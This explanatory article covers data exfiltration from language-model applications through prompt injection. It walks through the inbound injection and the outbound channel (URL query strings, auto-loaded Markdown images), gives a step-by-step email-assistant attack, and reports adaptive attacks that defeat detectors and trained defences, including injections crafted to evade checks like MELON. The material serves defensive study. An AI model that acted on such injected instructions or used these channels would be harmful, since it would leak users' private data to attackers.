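# Data exfiltration through prompt injection: how injected instructions and an outbound channel combine to leak data

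## Background: how a language-model application reads text and sends requests

Data exfiltration through prompt injection is a way of stealing information from an application built on a language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes instructions into something the application will read, such as an email or a web page. The application follows them, gathers private data it holds on a user's behalf, and sends the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Security engineers call the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it *exfiltration*. An *egress channel* is any path that carries information out of a system to where an outsider can observe it. The attack has an inbound half, in which outside text changes what the application does, and an outbound half, in which the data leaves. Both depend on ordinary features of the software.

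### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. It computes which token is likely to come next. The surrounding software appends that token and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Apart from the model's parameters, which are fixed by training, everything that shapes the answer is in this sequence, called the context.

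In an email assistant, the operator (the company that built it) writes standing instructions about tone and permitted tasks, called the *system prompt*. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software fetches the messages, joins the system prompt, the request and the messages into one text, and passes it to the model. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *Prompt injection* (2025) that the model receives this text as a list of integers, and that the conversion removes any distinction between the operator's instructions and other text, such as a stranger's email.

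Developers mark the boundaries with special tokens called role tags, which current models are trained on. The tags label each stretch of the sequence as system instructions, the user's words, or material fetched from outside. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes them as assigning levels of privilege, so that system instructions outrank the user, and fetched material should inform the answer but not be treated as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence, and a model follows them only to the extent that it has learned to in training.

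Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Only the tags differed, so the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then applied them to a conversation processed by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not show that every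 injection works by imitating a trusted voice, but it does make it hard to regard the tags as a security boundary.

Telephone networks once had the same defect. They carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone industry fixed this in the 1980s with Signaling System 7, a standard that moved control signals to a separate channel. Whistling then had no effect because the switch no longer took commands from the voice channel. A language model has no separate channel for commands.

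### Retrieval, tools and agents

Material in the context that comes from neither the operator nor the user often gets there by *retrieval*, in which the software searches a collection of documents for fragments that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Willison reports a case from June 2024 in which this went wrong without any attacker. A developer had built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's software projects and asked it about the meaning of life. It answered in the character of a witty gerbil. The search, which always returns the most similar fragments even if none are relevant, had retrieved a sample prompt from the release notes that asked for a gerbil, and the model followed it as an instruction.

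A *tool call* is a structured request from the model that the surrounding software carries out. The software first gives the model a list of available tools and the inputs each one needs. When a tool would help, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments. A sample call in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) names the tool `get_weather` and supplies one argument, the location New York. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The model never accesses the network or disk directly. It only outputs text that other programs act on, so a programmer can add a check between the model's output and the action.

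An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act in steps, for example by fetching pages, running code or sending messages. The software adds the result of each tool call to the sequence from which the model produces its next step. A page that an agent fetches in its second step can therefore influence the message it sends in its fifth.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to data sources such as files and databases and to tools such as search engines. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the current version dates from July 2026. MCP makes connections cheap, and a user can plug in a mail connector from one supplier and a web connector from another within minutes. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out, the supplier of a single tool cannot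 protect a user who combines it with others. (The trifecta of the title is private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system.)

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means instructions placed in text that a model processes, which make it do something its user or operator did not ask for. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a passage into French. The passage contained instructions to ignore that request and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. It did so even when a longer prompt warned of such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a form of security exploit and named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases.

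Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection has proved hard to reproduce in language models. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can read or delete the data. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar interface for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

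The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against relying on the analogy with SQL injection at all. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, notes that databases process commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He prefers the older concept of a *confused deputy*, a component with privileges that an outsider without them can induce to act on the outsider's behalf.

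In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. In an early public example from September 2022, people targeted a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Their posts made the bot talk nonsense, and one post got it to disclose its operator's instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

*Indirect* prompt injection arrives in content that the system reads, and the user may never see it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. They observed that an attacker needs no access to the victim's session and can instead place text where the victim's application is likely to retrieve it, such as a public web page (perhaps promoted through search-engine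 optimisation), code in a public repository, or an email sent to a mailbox that an assistant reads. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when they were invisible to the user. Greshake and colleagues also list a borderline case, in which a user copies a snippet from the attacker's site and pastes it into a chatbot along with instructions that the site has covertly added. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and described an assistant that reads instructions in an email, looks up personal data and sends it out by email.

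*Jailbreaking* differs from prompt injection, although people often use one name for both. A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to get past the safety rules trained into a model, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Willison uses "prompt injection" only when an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Usage is not settled, however. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes long regarding jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, until an online conversation changed that view. The security company Pillar Security notes that two standard references still classify jailbreaking this way, the top-ten list of language-model risks from the software-security foundation OWASP and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI.

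The narrower usage is better for discussing exfiltration. A request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address contains nothing that a safety filter would block, and it is a normal task when it comes from the user. Only its origin makes it an attack, so a detector trained on jailbreaks has no basis for flagging it.

Direct and indirect injection also differ in what the attacker can see. The person who coaxed the recruitment bot into revealing its instructions could read them in the bot's public reply, but someone who hides instructions in an email cannot see the victim's screen. Even if the assistant follows those instructions and writes the victim's passwords into its answer, the attacker learns nothing unless the answer, or something derived from it, reaches a place the attacker can observe.

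### What a web request carries

The most common vehicle for that journey is the web address, or URL. Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, set out the generic syntax that web addresses follow. Take an invented one:

`https://weather.example/forecast/today?city=Leeds&days=3`

The opening `https` names the protocol, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic. The *host*, `weather.example`, determines which server receives the request, and whoever registers a domain chooses that server. The *path*, `/forecast/today`, identifies the resource being requested. The *query string* follows the question mark and is a series of names and values separated by ampersands. Here it holds a city and a number of days, but a value can be any text, such as a search term, an order number or a paragraph of someone's diary, once the sender has replaced spaces and certain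 other characters with codes. The HTTP specification recommends that senders and recipients support request lines of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for about a thousand words of English.

When a browser or an agent requests this address, it connects to the host and sends the path and the query string. A typical server writes a line to its log for each request, with the time, the network address of the client, and the request itself:

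`09:14:02 203.0.113.7 "GET /forecast/today?city=Leeds&days=3"`

The log line may omit the host, but the log sits on that host's own server, so whoever runs the server has the complete address and knows that someone asked about Leeds. If the software that composed the address had put an account number in place of the city, the log would now contain the account number. The server does not have to return a page, because the data arrives with the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this risk for the company's own products, where an attacker who gets a model to load an address containing private data can read that data in the server's log.

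Web developers knew the danger of putting sensitive data in URLs well before language models. OWASP's *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL* forbids the practice because the data ends up in browser histories, server logs and the logs of any intermediaries. Daniel Miessler's *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (2015) explains that HTTPS hides the full address from eavesdroppers in transit, but the receiving server decrypts it and often logs it. This older advice was about secrets that honest sites left in their own records. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker owns the log, so HTTPS only hides the leaked data from third parties.

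An agent with a web-fetching tool can make such a request itself. An application with no tools may still cause one when it displays the model's answer. Models commonly format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks around a word produce italics or bold type. An image is written as `![description](address)`. Before showing the answer, the chat program converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, which turns this notation into an image element with the address as its source. The browser then immediately requests that address, as it does for other images on web pages, without asking the user.

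Unlike a link, an image in the same answer triggers a request without a click, and the user may notice at most a small broken picture. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could use this behaviour to send data out of Microsoft's chatbot, a flaw Microsoft fixed in June 2023. Because the request comes from the user's browser, restricting the model's tools does not stop it.

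## The pattern: private data, untrusted text and a way out

Reading mail, searching files and loading images are ordinary functions, and each is fairly safe by itself. The leak comes from a combination, which Willison named the *lethal trifecta* in June 2025. A system has it when it meets three conditions:

1. It has access to private data.
2. It is exposed to untrusted content, through any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model.
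3. It can communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

The last two conditions are broader than they sound. A mailbox meets the second because anyone can write to it. The third, as Willison defines it, includes a request to another program, an image the application loads, and even a link the user might not click. A single tool can meet all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which could expose the private material.

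OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes much the same combination using two terms from conventional software security, *source* and *sink*. In that field, source-sink analysis looks for paths that lack a check between the points where outside data enters a program and the points where that data could do harm, such as a database command. OpenAI uses *source* to mean a way to influence the system and *sink* to mean a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

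Willison's conditions describe data theft, while OpenAI's source and sink also cover fraud and sabotage. For example, a tool that deletes files is a sink, but it can't be used to steal them. OpenAI's version has no separate term for private data, which is part of the context that makes a sink dangerous. The word "source" can also mislead, because older work on privacy leaks often uses it for the secret itself.

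### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose Priya, who does the accounts for a small firm, uses an AI assistant that can search her mailbox and fetch web pages.

1. A stranger sends Priya an email about an overdue invoice. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, are instructions meant for an assistant.
2. On Monday Priya asks for a summary of the unread mail. The software fetches twelve messages, including the stranger's, and adds them to the context.
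3. The model outputs a tool call that searches the mailbox for the payroll password. The software runs the search with Priya's permissions and appends the result.
4. The model outputs a second tool call, to fetch a page from the stranger's host, with the password in the query string.
5. The stranger's server logs the address. The model then writes an accurate summary of the twelve messages, and Priya reads it.

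In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about a real attack of this kind on ChatGPT. The attack used an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It told the assistant to take an employee's name and address from another message and submit them to what it called a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's mail. OpenAI now counters such attacks partly with a check that detects when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

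### Taking away one condition at a time

Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing, but the stranger's instructions can still do other harm. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, surveyed live websites for *Fooling AI Agents* and found hidden text meant to make agents send $5,000 to a payment account, buy running shoes or delete a database. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites steering agents into cryptocurrency payments. Private data is also hard to remove completely, because the conversation itself is usually private. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT are attempts to extract something the user has said or shown to it.

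Without the untrusted text, Priya's assistant would read only messages that she or her firm had written. Nobody outside could then steer it, though mistakes and dishonest colleagues would remain risks. But an email assistant needs to read mail from strangers, and outside text also gets in by less obvious routes. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that many assistants automatically preview any web address mentioned in a conversation. The page's title and hidden description then enter the context, although the user never asked for them.

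If there is no way out, the model may still find the payroll password and print it in the summary, but only Priya sees it. The attacker can still make the model delete messages or falsify the summary. A falsified answer can also trick the user into leaking the data. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a transfer of €0.02 with instructions in its description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the banking app. A customer who believes such a message may hand over the password, and controls on the assistant's own connections would not detect this.

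### The conjunction as a formula

Let F be the event that the system follows the injected instructions, and C the event that some usable channel to the attacker is open. For one attempt against a system that holds private data,

P(leak) = P(F) × P(C | F)

where P(C | F) is the probability that a channel is open given that the system has followed the instructions. A leak requires both events, so this is the ordinary rule for the probability of two things happening together. Willison's second condition enters through P(F), which is zero if no attacker's text can reach the model, and the third enters through P(C | F). The first condition is taken as given.

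The two events are often dependent, and the rule allows for that. Some software withdraws web access once an agent has read outside text, so the channel tends to be closed in the runs where an injection could have taken hold. An injection can also make the agent more likely to find an open channel, since an agent following an attacker's instructions may try one route after another, including some that its normal work never uses. How often an agent contacts outside hosts on an ordinary day is therefore the wrong value for the second factor.

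A defender can prevent the leak by bringing either factor to zero. If P(C | F) is zero, the attacker receives nothing even if the system follows every injection, and if P(F) is zero, the channels can stay open. A small but nonzero factor gives much weaker protection. If P(F) is the 50% from OpenAI's example and one followed injection in ten has an open channel, the chance of a leak is 5% for one email. For twenty emails, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the attempts are independent.

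Vendors have mostly worked on the second factor, C, when repairing particular products. Willison lists 17 attacks of this type, reported between April 2023 and June 2025, on products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Such a fix sets the probability to zero for one route, but C covers every route, including those nobody has listed yet, so it is much harder to show that C is zero.

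### Two older relatives

Norm Hardy described the *confused deputy* in 1988, from a case on a shared commercial computer. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to alter that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records.

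Priya's assistant is in the compiler's position, with access to a mailbox that the stranger cannot open. Lan and colleagues see one difference from the classical problem, where it is unclear whom the deputy is serving. In their version it is unclear what the user intended, because the request to summarise a page and the instruction inside the page both reach the model as text. This weakens the classical remedy, which requires whoever makes a request to also supply the permission for it. Priya has the right to search her mailbox and has lent that right to the assistant, so a check on her permissions would pass.

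An agent can also be a confused deputy without any injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail and calendar, and even a perfect filter for hostile text would not have prevented this.

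OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the clerk, so other systems cap the refunds. The comparison is helpful because it puts the limit outside the person or program being deceived.

The other related attack is *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send a web request they choose, for instance by entering an internal address where a site expects a link to a picture. The purpose is usually to reach machines behind a firewall that trust the server. In exfiltration, the request carries data out to an external address, so a filter that blocks only internal addresses doesn't stop it. Lan and colleagues consider the language-model version more powerful because the attacker can describe the goal in plain language without knowing the format of the tool call. However, their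 own sample attack still specifies the address and where in it to put the secret.

### What falls outside

Training-data extraction is a different kind of leak, in which the attacker questions a language model until it reproduces private text memorised in its parameters during training. The attacker is the user and reads the result on screen, and no third party's text is involved. Exfiltration through prompt injection takes data that the software has put in the model's context, such as a payroll password, so even a model trained on no private data can still leak it.

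System-prompt leaks usually fall outside the definition as well, because the attacker is the user and reads the operator's instructions in the reply, as with the recruitment bot. A leak does fit the definition if a web page, rather than the user, supplies the injection and the page's owner then receives the operator's instructions.

An attacker doesn't need injection if someone sabotaged the model or agent before deployment, because the hostile behaviour is already built in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* covers findings by the security company ESET on such agents, including one that could steal credentials as well as do its advertised job. Such an agent is closer to a trojan, a harmful program posing as a useful one. Vetting the supplier helps against this kind of agent but doesn't help Priya, because her supplier is honest.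 Controlling outgoing connections is relevant to both cases.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent has no web access but can write to a shared document that the attacker can open. No request goes to an outside server, so a firewall would record nothing unusual. The third condition still holds, because the attacker can read what the agent writes. The GitHub server is an example, since anyone can read a pull request in a public repository. Whether the condition holds depends on who can read what the agent writes, and the boundary of the company's network is a poor guide to that.

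Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, which allows an attack to span several sessions. Suppose an agent with no web access reads an attacker's email and saves a note containing private data and an instruction to send it. In a second session, the agent has web access and reads nothing from outside, but it loads the note and sends the data. Neither session meets all three conditions, so the conditions have to be checked across all the sessions that share a memory.

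An assistant can also leak a secret by showing a link whose address contains it, but the secret leaves only if the user clicks. Security researchers call a leak *zero-click* when it needs no further action from the user once the system has processed the attacker's text, so this leak doesn't qualify. It still meets Willison's third condition. In the formula, the chance of a click becomes part of P(C | F), which lowers that factor without bringing it to zero.

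The last case is a plain mistake. Priya asks the assistant to send a colleague the agenda, and it attaches the salary list. The colleague has no right to see salaries, so this is a serious leak, but no outsider steered the system and P(F) does not describe it. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped it, because the colleague is an approved recipient of Priya's mail.

### From demonstrations to crime

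Researchers carried out most of the known attacks and reported them to the vendors. Evidence about criminals comes mainly from security companies that look for hostile text on the open web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notices telling AI agents to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and these were crude. The one example Google shows is a site owner's experiment. Malicious injections, a category that includes vandalism, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers.

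Unit 42 drew a stronger conclusion in March 2026, that attackers were actively using the technique as a weapon, but its figures are less dramatic. The most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and bypassing automated content moderation (9.5%). Its example of an attempted data leak was in plain view in a page footer. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement with 24 separate injections meant to fool an automated reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working review system.

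Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold on closed criminal forums by July 2026, from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Several of the samples are designed to exfiltrate data. One is an invitation that the victim's calendar adds without anyone accepting it, and it directs an agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether agents would act on one of the PDF samples, given where the text sits in the file. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works so well. In August, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

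Google, Unit 42 and Proofpoint report no victims whose data criminals stole this way. This is less reassuring than it seems, because all three observe the planted instructions rather than the thefts that might follow. A successful theft would appear in the logs of the victim's software and the attacker's server, and Priya would have no reason to check because her summary was accurate.

The newest case involves a cloud provider rather than researchers or a criminal gang. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese company said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. It had been using the prompts to combat abuse.

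## How reliably injection itself can be prevented

The firm that sells Priya's assistant could try to bring P(F) to zero, so that the assistant reads the stranger's email without following its instructions. It might label the email as untrusted in the prompt, train the model to disregard commands in fetched text, or run a detector over the mail before the model receives it. All three are difficult because ordinary mail is also full of instructions ("please pay by Friday", "send the signed copy to Anna"), and Priya wants the assistant to act on some of them. The defence has to distinguish the instructions she wants followed from the stranger's, often from the text alone.

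Developers usually report the strength of a defence as an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. Many published evaluations replay a fixed set of injections that worked on an earlier model, and the defence blocks nearly all of them. But a real attacker can learn what the defence is and rewrite the injection until it gets through.

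### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences in this second way. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two mainly target jailbreaks.

Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program generates injections, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the promising injections. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores are also used to adjust the weights of the model that writes the attacks, so its later attempts improve. A third version uses the target's internals to calculate which wording changes would help, but the researchers found such methods unreliable. They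 also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

The researchers attacked each of the twelve defences with the method they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, reasoning that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

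### Labels and reminders in the prompt

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to attend to the trusted part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task, so the model has to recognise that a passage competes with that task.

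Repeating the user's request does not help when an injection presents its malicious steps as the way to fulfil that request. In one example that Nasr and colleagues published, the injected text was disguised as an access policy that required a few steps before the user's request could go ahead. One of the steps was to invite an outsider into the company's Slack workspace.

The researchers tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated tasks, such as handling messages, while attack text arrives in its tool results. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The human competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The same kinds of attack worked with and without these defences. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding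 that role tags hardly affect how a model classifies a passage.

### Training, and the attempt at a separate channel

A developer can instead train the model on examples of injections so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. Of the twelve, StruQ (short for "structured queries") comes closest to the parameterised query that solved SQL injection. It puts the instruction and the data in separate slots, divided by reserved markers, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the first. As with role tags, though, this separation is only a learned behaviour.

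Researchers tested StruQ by checking whether text in the data slot could make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case they tried. Most of its successful attempts imitated system-level instructions, which the model had learned to expect in the instruction slot.

Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injections when it works as an agent. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with their search attack.

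This kind of training covers the attacks in the training set and attacks similar to them, so an attacker can look for a different kind. The same problem arose with image classifiers. The training that made them meaningfully robust generated new attacks against the current model at every stage, and it protected only against the type of attack used. A low score on a known set of attacks is therefore very weak evidence that training has succeeded, although the 96% doesn't prove that training must fail.

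### Scanning text before the model reads it

A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It can screen the input to any model without changes to that model, which makes it easy to sell and install. It has to recognise hostile intent, generally without knowing what the user asked for or how the user's company works.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search attack, which received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the others. One successful injection was a short office note saying that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. Nothing in the wording is suspicious. Whether the note is an attack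 depends on whether the company has such a policy, which the detector cannot check.

OpenAI makes the same point about products sold as "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as malicious or regular. Fully developed attacks usually get past them, because spotting one is as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. For example, the restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT reads like many genuine emails.

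A stricter detection threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate email. Suppose one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. It will then raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. An operator who finds this intolerable will loosen the threshold, and the detector will start to miss attacks, beginning with those that look most like ordinary email.

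Two of the twelve defences measure the text's effect on a model instead of classifying the text. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it. The researchers defeated this defence with text that redefined the user's task without cancelling it. For instance, a model told to judge a passage's sentiment classified it as spam or not spam instead. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time.

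MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call cannot have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an injection. This works even if the injection is worded like innocent office mail. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the search attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. The rate rose to 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked. The improved injections were written to do nothing if the text was only being summarised.

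Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. Most attackers so far seem to be unsophisticated, since the attempts at data theft that Google found in its survey of the open web were crude.

### How far the adaptive results reach

The rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original test where they could. The 71% for PIGuard and the 96% for Meta SecAlign therefore measure different things. Many of the attacks also relied on advantages that a stranger writing to Priya wouldn't have, such as seeing the detector's confidence score or making thousands of attempts without penalty.

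This second reservation is weaker than it seems, because the stranger can open an account with the same assistant and practise on a private mailbox before sending anything to Priya. The human competitors also had only limited feedback from the systems they attacked, yet on a selected subset of scenarios they succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result took several hundred people, and no single attacker would do as well, but one person can write a successful injection that then circulates.

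In August 2025, shortly before these results appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against such attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a good deal since then.

### Rates for recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives unusually detailed figures on how often a model followed an injected instruction. These figures therefore estimate P(F), not how often data leaked.

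The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many different models. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. Against Fable 5.1, without safeguards specific to injection, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

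This is a large improvement on anything in the 2025 study, but the attacks are a fixed set that Gray Swan updates from time to time. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to score worse because people wrote the attacks for them, so Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also means that nobody designed the attacks for Fable 5.1.

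For coding and screen control, the company also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that is optimised on the same scenarios used in the test. For browsing, it replayed attacks first developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. In the results for Fable 5.1 below, "probes" are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and "auto mode" adds another classifier, which blocks dangerous tool calls.

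| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | none | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | none | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
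| Screen control, Shade attacker | 200 | none | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Screen control, Shade attacker | 200 | probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, replayed attacks | 10 | none | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing, replayed attacks | 10 | auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the attack success rate for coding was 0.3% after fifteen attempts. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in more than half of its single attempts at coding tasks. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

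The coding figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, which takes over when a request triggers a cybersecurity or biology filter. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of the injections in them worked. The newer model may be very robust, or the requests that triggered no filter may have been easier to resist. For a customer it hardly matters which model failed, since the product as sold includes the fallback.

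Robustness does not always rise with capability. With extended reasoning on and no probes, Opus 5 followed the stronger attacker's injections in 90.93% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a less powerful line of models, did so in 19.47%.

The best result in the table, 0% with auto mode, combines the effect of the probes with that of a second layer, which acts on what the model tries to do after it has read the attacker's text. Anthropic's figures do not separate the two contributions, so the result cannot be credited to preventing injection alone.

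Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually cannot optimise against the exact deployment, and two hundred attempts on one victim might well attract notice. This applies to a stranger who picks Priya at random, but less so to an attacker who can practise on a copy of a widely used product.

According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a screen with extended reasoning and no safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 screen-control scenarios after the same number of attempts, which is a real improvement unless the attacker had become weaker.

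In a constrained coding environment, by contrast, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. By September, a stronger attacker was breaking later Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. The zero success rate in February was accurate for the attack used at the time, but it did not indicate how well a better attack would do.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the injection came directly through the chat, but it failed more often when the injection arrived through tools and external content. An attacker who wants to steal someone else's data depends on this indirect route.

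### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

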